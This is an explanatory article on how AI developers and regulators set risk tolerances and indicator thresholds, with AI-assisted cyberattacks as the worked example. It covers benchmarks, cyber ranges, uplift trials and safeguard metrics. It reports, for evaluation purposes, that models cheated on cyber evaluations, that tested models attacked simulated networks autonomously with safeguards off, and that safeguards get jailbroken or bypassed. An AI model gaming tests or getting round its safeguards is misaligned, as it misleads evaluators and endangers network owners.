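# Risk Thresholds Set by Key Risk Indicators, with Cyberattack Assistance as the Example

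## What a risk threshold is

In AI safety, a risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance by a developer or a regulator, at which the developer must add protections or stop. Thresholds are meant to help with decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose a company's new model solves 55% of the exercises in a benchmark of hacking tasks, where its predecessor solved 40%. Most customers want help with ordinary programming, some defend computer networks for a living, and a few would use the model to break into those networks. The company can't decide whether to release the model from the score alone, because the score measures the model's performance on the benchmark and doesn't show how much damage might follow.

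The question is harder to settle in launch week, because by then everyone involved wants to launch. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the non-profit SaferAI, puts most of the risk management work before the final training run, partly to avoid the commercial pressure that builds around release dates.

Five terms recur in this kind of planning. The example figures come from a case that Campos and colleagues invented for illustration, and nobody has shown that these numbers are the right ones.

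| Term | Meaning | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | The chance that criminals using the model cause $500 million of damage within a year |
| Risk tolerance | The limit on likelihood and severity that the developer must not exceed | That chance must stay below 1% a year |
| Key risk indicator (KRI) | A measurable signal that serves as a proxy for a risk | The model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises |
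| Indicator threshold | The value or described level of an indicator at which safeguards become mandatory | A score of 60% on Cybench |
| Safeguard | Any measure that lowers risk | Security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |

An indicator's sole advantage is that it can be measured. Anyone with access to the model can run the benchmark, but there is no way to measure the yearly chance of a large attack directly. The indicator is only as good as the reasoning that connects a score to a harm.

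### Two uses of one phrase

Writers on AI use "risk threshold" for two different things. Some mean a limit on harm, such as a requirement that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Campos and colleagues call such a limit a risk tolerance and give "risk thresholds" as another name for it.

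Others use the term to mean a measured level that triggers action. Meta's safety policy, for example, defines its "high" and "moderate" risk thresholds by uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone towards carrying out a threatening scenario. The definition includes no probability or sum of money. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

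If a company sets the trigger without the limit, its policy specifies when staff must act but not how much harm their action must prevent, so outsiders cannot judge whether the trigger is in the right place. Campos and colleagues found that the whole industry was in this position in early 2025. No developer had explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they describe, but each had set one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, in a form that most outsiders could not interpret.

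To avoid confusion, it helps to use separate terms. A "risk tolerance" is the limit on harm, and an "indicator threshold" is the measured level that triggers a response. The most common type of indicator threshold is a "capability threshold," which describes what a model can do.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of older industries write tolerances as numbers, and the small print matters a good deal. The US aviation limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to attach probabilities to system failures in 1982, after designers had given airliners so many safety-critical functions that older, simpler checks no longer sufficed. In its current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the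 agency counts a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The rate is an average over a whole fleet:

average probability per flight hour = expected occurrences over the operating life of all aircraft of the type ÷ total hours those aircraft will fly

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to the expected occurrences of a single failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how it was derived. If aircraft systems account for a tenth of accidents, the accident record worked out at four systems-related accidents per 10 million hours. The objective was to improve on that, so the target for all systems together became less than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and sharing the target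 equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The tolerance for all systems-related accidents together is therefore a hundred times higher than one in a billion. Campos and colleagues blur this distinction when they present one in a billion as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

British nuclear regulation uses two limits for a person's annual risk of death. Both appear in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable, and anything between the two is tolerable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and the lower limit is the same.

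Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the zones help inspectors decide how hard to press them. Below the lower limit, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and ask for no further improvement. Above the upper limit, an existing plant may keep running only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement can be made in the short term, and inspectors then look for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as possible. Failing that, they consider a shutdown. ONR now calls the lower limit the "regulatory focus level" rather than the "basic safety objective", the name used in its earlier guidance. The new name fits the draft's warning that the figure is not a target.

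ONR has a separate pair of limits for accidents that kill 100 or more people: 1 in 100,000 a year and 1 in 10 million a year for a site. These come closest in form to a tolerance for cyberattacks, since they attach a yearly probability to an event of a given size. (ONR's own name for such measures is "risk indicators", although they are estimates of the risk itself and not proxies for it.)

Neither regulator decides by the number alone. The FAA wants numerical analysis to supplement engineering judgement, and its guidance does not have the force of law. ONR's risk framework has no legal status either.

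A tolerance for AI-assisted cyberattacks could take the same form. Campos and colleagues prefer to set a yearly probability of a stated amount of damage. Where damage is hard to quantify, they accept the probability of a described event, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. As the aviation case shows, the tolerance also needs a unit, such as one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each keep the yearly chance of a $500 million attack at 1%, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is nearly 10%, so a 1% limit for each company allows much more risk than a 1% limit for the industry.

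The cause of the harm also differs. The FAA asks manufacturers to account for external events such as storms and bird strikes, but its definition of those events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. A cyberattack is intentional, and the attacker can change methods when a defence works.

### Compute, capability and risk

Besides limits on harm and triggers on capability, AI policy uses thresholds on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Some experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) valued these thresholds because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers can game the measure and that it can quickly become ineffective. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy.

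Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in hacking skill if one has learned from far more code. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to outside tools, which adds nothing to its training compute. Training compute is suitable as a first filter, to pick out untested models that deserve a closer look.

A model crosses a capability threshold when it has a given skill, however it acquired that skill. Testers can check for the skill by having the model attempt the task. But the test doesn't measure factors outside the model, including how many people would misuse it, what those people could already do without it, and how well their targets defend themselves. The same skill can lead to a great deal of harm in one year and little in a later year, after defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits.

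Of the three, only a risk tolerance refers directly to the harm people want to avoid, which makes it the most principled and the hardest to check. To show that a model keeps within a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million attack, analysts need to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they succeed with and without the model, and how large the resulting losses are. Campos and colleagues concede that no one can rigorously show with current methods that a developer has stayed within such a limit.

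Some areas of aviation have the same difficulty. The FAA considers the probabilities of an emergency evacuation impossible to determine because so many factors can lead to one. For some cabin safety equipment, it therefore asks manufacturers for particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability calculation.

A developer can use both the tolerance and the capability threshold, for different purposes. It first decides how much harm is too much, then works out which capabilities would bring a model to that point, and makes its release decisions by testing for those capabilities. Campos and colleagues follow this order and pair each indicator threshold with a required level of protection. The second step is the weakest, because if the reasoning from harm to capability is wrong, a model can pass every test and still exceed the developer's tolerance.

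### How the idea reached AI

Key risk indicators are part of general risk management. Campos and colleagues draw on a 2005 review in which Raz and Hillson found five risk management steps common to most industries. Acceptable levels of risk are set in the first step, planning.

AI companies started with capabilities instead. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year. Campos and colleagues write that these early policies hardly drew on the risk management literature and, as a result, lacked a well-defined risk tolerance, quantitative or even semi-quantitative estimates of risk, and a systematic search for risks.

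Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework explaining when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". The companies would set these thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others where appropriate. If safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

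A day later, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI* (2024), the UK government press release that closed the summit, already mixes the two senses of the phrase. It describes the work on shared thresholds as including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, which is a matter of triggers. Its examples are help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. It does not mention cyberattacks, although METR counts them among the three threats that company policies cover most often.

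SaferAI's framework of February 2025 combined the two traditions. Campos and colleagues treated the companies' capability thresholds as thresholds on key risk indicators. They added key control indicators, which are measurable signals of how well safeguards work, and tied both to an explicit risk tolerance.

Rule-makers have mostly adopted the trigger. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may also include risk estimates in the definition. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither provision sets a maximum probability of harm.

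In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, most of them stated in words rather than as benchmark scores. As of late 2026, companies are using these policies and still changing them. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cybersecurity level of its framework.

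## Key risk indicators and what they measure

How well a threshold warns of risk depends on the indicator it uses. There are many possible indicators for AI-assisted cyberattacks, from a model's answers to quiz questions to records of real intrusions. They differ in how early they change and how much they reveal about harm.

### What makes a signal usable

A good indicator has four properties: testers can measure it repeatedly under the same conditions, it changes before the harm occurs, it has a known link to the harm, and it is hard to game.

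Repeating a test reliably requires a fixed computation budget, because a model's score depends on how much computation it may use. Testers usually set this budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in mid-2026 that raising the usual limits changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the field appears to progress. An indicator threshold such as "60% on Cybench" is therefore incomplete without a stated budget.

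A key risk indicator needs to change early, because safeguards take time to build and a company that finds out its model is dangerous only after people have been harmed is too late to protect them.

A risk model links the indicator to harm by describing, step by step, how a capability leads to damage. Where data are missing, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. They would ask specialists which security task an AI model would have to complete to raise a cybercrime group's chance of deploying malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. That task could then serve as the indicator. However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many existing cyber thresholds use only capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and are weakly connected to empirical evidence.

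A developer can game a test by training a model on tasks much like those in it. The model can also game the test by reaching an answer through a shortcut, which earns the point without showing the skill. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Tests of the model itself are internal indicators. A developer can run them before release, so they give early warning, but linking their results to harm requires many assumptions. External indicators, such as observed criminal use or new tools built around models, are closer to the harm but usually appear later. Because outside tools can make a finished model more capable, a developer that tests each model only once may miss a rise in risk. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining capability tests with analysis of the threat landscape and assessments of impact.

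### Question sets and capture-the-flag tasks

The question set is the indicator furthest from real harm. Testers give a model hundreds of questions, and a program scores the answers. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that it can do what it describes. The method is quick and cheap, so it is useful for deciding which models need closer testing.

In capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), the model gets access to a deliberately flawed system and must find and exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Submitting the right flag proves success, so scoring needs no human judgement. Testers can also rerun the task in an isolated environment. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) calls these contests the de facto benchmark for AI agents in security.

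Cybench is a public collection of such tasks, and a model's score is the share it solves. AISI has its own suite, graded in four levels from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

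A high score on hard CTFs shows technical skill, but each task tests that skill in isolation. An intruder in a company's network has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, sometimes over weeks, while trying not to be noticed. Ghanem's (2025) talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* listed the weaknesses of CTFs as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring.

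Public benchmark tasks can also end up in training data, so a model may recall a solution that it could not have worked out. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the security company Irregular gives this as its reason for keeping its own test designs private. But outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are any good.

### Exploit-writing tests

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. In a typical exploit-writing test, testers give the model a known flaw and ask it to write an exploit. They measure how often the exploit achieves a stated effect, such as running code the attacker chose.

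After someone publishes a flaw, its discoverers and the software's makers try to get it fixed before attackers exploit it. A high score indicates fairly directly that a model can write exploits quickly, which leaves the owners of unpatched systems less time. The score doesn't cover the rest of an attack, such as reaching the vulnerable machine or staying hidden afterwards. These tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. The company suspected contamination, so it then built a new set from more recent flaws.

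Some testers go further and leave the model to find the flaw as well. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware and includes the discovery of zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on it:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
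| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and the older model also did slightly better on the hard ones. Experts' difficulty ratings are evidently not a reliable guide to how difficult a task is for a model. This is a problem for any threshold of the form "solves tasks that experts consider hard", since a model may solve some of those tasks well before it solves tasks that look easier.

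### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a whole attack. Testers score how many steps it completes or whether it reaches a final goal. The model has to combine skills and recover from its own mistakes, so a high score is better evidence of how it would perform in a real network than a high CTF score is. However, a range still leaves out much of what makes real networks difficult.

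AISI's first widely reported range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

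Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had already found the same pattern in seven earlier models. Performance on its ranges rose log-linearly with computation, so each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no observed plateau. The average of 22 steps therefore describes the model's performance with 100 million tokens, and an attacker with a larger budget could expect more.

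The Last Ones was also easier than a well-defended network. It had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and the attack started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

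AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months building one of them, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps, and the designers did not plant a route to the goal. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects its machines. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route through it.

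The models had to recover a stored administrator credential from the research network. They had no login details and received the objective with no hints. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the medians:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
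| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The most serious of AISI's many caveats is that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they effectively started past the outer defences. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will separately test starting outside and inside the network.

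Several other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team watched the network or responded to incidents. One Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

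According to Help Net Security's description of AISI's technical report, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results. AISI treats its findings as a lower bound on the models' abilities. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The results are strong evidence that a model can move through a hardened network without help, starting from a foothold inside it. They are much weaker evidence about attacks from outside, and they provide almost no evidence about whether a model can evade people looking for an intruder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The two views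 can fit together because, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Trials with human attackers

Ranges and CTFs usually measure what a model does alone. A human uplift study measures what people do with it. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI and compare the results:

uplift = share of the AI group that succeeds − share of the control group that succeeds

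The control group provides a baseline, which the other tests lack. If attackers could already do something without the model, the uplift is small, even if the model itself scores high. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the method's difficulties and write that such studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment and safety.

The most direct evidence in cyber comes from a trial that RAND, a non-profit research institution, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants of different skill levels challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems and discovering flaws. Half had access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

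The trial's estimates of uplift for completing any of the three full attack chains were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. The trial split 157 people by skill and then by access to AI, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

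Where AI helped novices, it helped most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but did not help them equally throughout. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, whereas AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off.

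RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, and four weeks later its own researchers reported a stronger result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. They ran it with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. Participants in the trial had used the models as chatbots and had up to eight hours.

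The retest had no human participants and no control group, so it did not measure uplift directly. But the original trial had shown that people without AI almost never finished the harder challenges. If a novice can run the tool as the researchers did, uplift on those challenges went from almost none to nearly complete. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install. They also saw one model build on progress a different model had left in a target system, which saved time and money. Testers who want comparable results therefore need to restore the system fully between runs.

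Larger datasets exist, but they are less controlled. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, had 1,337 registered human-only teams and 156 teams using AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams, and that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the gap may reflect which teams chose to use it.

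A good trial measures something closer to real harm than any test of a model alone, but it is slow and expensive. By the time this one appeared, attackers could use better tools than the ones its main finding described. Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and names controlled trials as a way to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the policy never specifies how much uplift is material. Without that number, Amazon could run a perfect trial and still not know whether its model had crossed the threshold.

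### Misuse after release

Observed misuse is the indicator closest to harm, because the harm has at least begun. Analysts can count confirmed cases, record the damage, and estimate how much of the work a model did. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Such a case shows that real attackers can use the capability against real targets, which no simulation can show.

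The count of attacks is harder to interpret because it includes only those that someone detected and traced to an AI model. It can rise because detection improved, or stay flat because criminals moved to models that nobody monitors. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that would let security teams and AI companies match misuse of models against malicious activity in the outside world.

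The strength of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is an external indicator that changes before crime figures do. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. This matters because, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains, users can easily bypass the safeguards on open-weight models, and no company controls access to them. A closed model's score is therefore also a rough forecast of what attackers will be able to run on their own machines within a year.

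### When every model passes

Suppose a developer sets an indicator threshold at 60% on a benchmark, and within a year the benchmark saturates, with every new model scoring close to 100%. Each model has still passed 60%, so the safeguards tied to that level should stay in place. But the developer can no longer use the benchmark to tell whether the newest model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the last, or use a low score as reassurance.

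Models have already reached the limits of several cyber tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May 2026, AISI's researchers were warning that the latest models had begun to exceed the limits of AISI's evaluation framework. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. Sperisen and colleagues think that capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) in general may be approaching saturation.

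Once a pass rate reaches 100%, it can't show further improvement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the later model needed less than half the time and money. At the median costs AISI measured, $10,000 would pay for about 23 successful runs with GPT-6 Astra and nearly 60 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures cover tokens at public prices, though the models had their safeguards off and ordinary customers can't buy them in that form. If attackers are limited by money or time, risk can rise while the pass rate stays the same. A developer can detect some of this improvement by recording cost and speed along with success.

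Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimated in February 2026 that this "time horizon", for tasks completed with 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the trend. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, but testers still need tasks long enough to make the best models fail.

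The obvious remedy is a harder test, but it may not stay hard for long. AISI had expected no publicly available model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute had been revising its forecasts upwards all year and that models still progressed faster than it predicted. A very hard test can also be uninformative, because a test that every model fails reveals as little as one that every model passes. Both OpenAI models scored zero on the Elite level of FrontierCyber, for example, so it currently gives no sign of how close either came to succeeding.

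Older tests can remain useful for weaker models. In July 2026, The Last Ones was already within reach of the best systems, but UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, still found a significant gap on it between those systems and Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release Kimi K3 with open weights.

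For the strongest models, AISI and RAND both want tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests would be more realistic, but Sperisen and colleagues warn that they cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might score lower one month only because it faced a better team, which makes the indicator less repeatable.

Including active defence in the tests would also correct a bias. Nearly all current tests measure only attack, although defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

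## How an indicator threshold, a required safeguard and a risk tolerance fit together

A test result can guide a decision only if someone has settled beforehand what should follow from it. In SaferAI's framework, the developer pairs each indicator threshold with a required level of protection and derives both from a limit on harm. The procedure that Campos and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

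1. The developer fixes a risk tolerance, for example a 1% yearly chance that its model enables an attack causing $500 million of damage.
2. It builds a risk model, with a probability or quantity for each step from capability to damage where possible.
3. From the risk model it derives pairs of thresholds. Each pair has the form "if the model scores at least this much, the safeguards must be at least this strong".
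4. It measures the model's capabilities and the strength of the safeguards, and keeps measuring both.
5. If the safeguards can't reach the required strength, it puts development on hold until they can.

The risk model is necessary because a benchmark score isn't expressed in units of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from SaferAI, treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. One example starts with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. Analysts then ask whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. If they can estimate the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, they can multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of its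 final outcome. A test score alone doesn't supply those probabilities, so analysts also need data on real attacks or expert judgement.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of an indicator threshold paired with a safeguard. Once a model scores 60% on Cybench, "maintaining cyber security level 3" becomes necessary to keep the yearly chance of at least $500 million in damage below 1%. (The published sentence reads "economic damages below $500M", evidently a slip.) The security levels come from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, which ranks protection by how easily different kinds of attacker could steal the model.

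The safeguards in the example would be an incomplete defence against misuse. Strong security stops criminals from stealing the model, but they could still misuse it through a paid account. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the developer would also have to set a requirement for safeguards that apply to ordinary users, such as refusals and misuse detection.

### Why two choices determine the third

One condition links the three quantities:

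R(k, c) ≤ T

Here k is the model's level on the key risk indicator, c is the strength of the safeguards, and T is the risk tolerance. R, the residual risk, is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. It rises as the model becomes more capable and falls as the safeguards become stronger. Campos and colleagues say that setting any two of k, c and T determines the third.

- If T and k are fixed, the condition gives the weakest safeguards the developer may use.
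- If T and c are fixed, it gives the most capable model the developer may build.
- If k and c are fixed, R(k, c) is the risk the developer is actually running, and therefore the lowest tolerance it could truthfully claim to meet.

Developers are mostly in the second position. According to Campos and colleagues, few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so safeguard strength is often fixed and developers can mainly vary capability. A company that has never stated a risk tolerance is in the third position, because its model's capabilities and its safeguards together imply one.

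Each pair of thresholds must also cover a range of models. Suppose the next threshold after 60% on Cybench is 80%. Level 3 security must then keep the risk within the tolerance for a model that scores 79%, not just one that scores 60%. Above the last threshold, the range has no upper limit, so once the benchmark saturates, the developer can no longer tell from the score whether its strongest required safeguard is still enough.

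R can also change while k and c stay the same, as attackers' tools and their targets' defences improve, so developers need to watch external indicators as well as their own test results.

### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The developer's tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack. "Unmitigated risk" is the yearly chance if the developer released the model with no safeguards, and the safeguards remove a share c of that risk:

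residual risk = unmitigated risk × (1 − c)

To keep the residual risk within the tolerance, the developer needs:

c ≥ 1 − (tolerance ÷ unmitigated risk)

| Unmitigated risk per year | Share that safeguards must remove | Share that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% |

The middle column understates how much harder the requirement becomes to meet as unmitigated risk rises. When that risk goes from 4% to 10%, the required share rises only from 75% to 90%, but the developer must cut the share that gets past its safeguards by more than half, from 25% to 10%.

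Now suppose the best available safeguards remove 85% of the risk. The highest unmitigated risk they can handle is 1% ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7% a year. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must stop until it has better safeguards. A model with an unmitigated risk of 10% would leave a residual risk of 1.5%, which is above the 1% tolerance.

Near the limit, a small error in the estimated effect of the safeguards matters. If they remove 80% of the risk instead of 85%, a model with an unmitigated risk of 6.7% has a residual risk of about 1.3%, a third above the tolerance. A developer that isn't sure of the higher figure could plan with 80% and stop at an unmitigated risk of 5%, which leaves a safety margin of 1.7 percentage points.

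The share of risk removed is also different from the share of harmful requests blocked. If a filter blocks 85% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 80% chance of getting through at least once. With the same filter, closing the account after two blocked requests lowers that chance to 28%, unless the attacker opens another account. A developer therefore needs the risk model to interpret measurements of its safeguards as well as measurements of capability.

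### Three kinds of control indicator

A key control indicator shows whether the safeguards are working and sums up their combined effect, ideally in a single number. Campos and colleagues want developers to decide how much protection they need before choosing the measures that will provide it. They distinguish three kinds of indicator, each for a different kind of safeguard.

**Containment** indicators measure how well the developer controls access to the model. Continuous measurements are difficult because a company can't count the thefts that its security would have prevented. Campos and colleagues accept a described security level as a substitute if outside auditors confirm it.

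**Deployment** indicators measure how well safeguards work when people use the model. For misuse, they mainly measure how easily users can "jailbreak" the model, or get around its refusals. A developer can measure this before release with a jailbreak benchmark, or afterwards by counting jailbroken interactions per month. The monthly count comes from real use but, like counts of real attacks, includes only detected cases.

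**Assurance** indicators are for models so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't cause serious harm even though it could. One possible indicator is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given accuracy. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no one had demonstrated a process that gives strong assurance for large language models, so for now they ask developers for a credible plan to develop one.

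Containment and deployment indicators matter most when the risk is that criminals will use a model to attack computer networks, while assurance matters more when the model might start an attack that nobody asked for.

Touzet and colleagues argue that a numerical tolerance isn't enough for the most severe harms. All five safety-critical fields they reviewed have some requirements that don't depend on probability. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, must show that a plane can still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues think some AI risks are so severe that their probability must be zero. In the invented example, a tolerance of zero would require safeguards that remove 100% of the risk. The researchers accept that current AI can't meet such a standard, because developers train models on data instead of designing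 them from parts that engineers can check one by one. They call for research into systems that can be proved safe.

### Dividing the tolerance among capabilities

A model that is good at hacking may also be good at biology, and each skill adds risk. Campos and colleagues therefore treat the risk tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding could give more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other harms. Campos and colleagues suggest that experts guide this division by weighing the expected benefits of each capability, the company's priorities and the model's intended use.

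Dividing the risk tolerance between cyberattacks and other harms changes the point at which the developer must stop. Suppose the developer in the invented example reserves 0.4 percentage points of its 1% tolerance for other harms, leaving 0.6 for cyberattacks. With safeguards that remove 85% of the risk, the highest acceptable unmitigated cyber risk falls from 6.7% to 4% a year. The developer would then have to set a lower Cybench threshold, even though neither the model nor its safeguards had changed.

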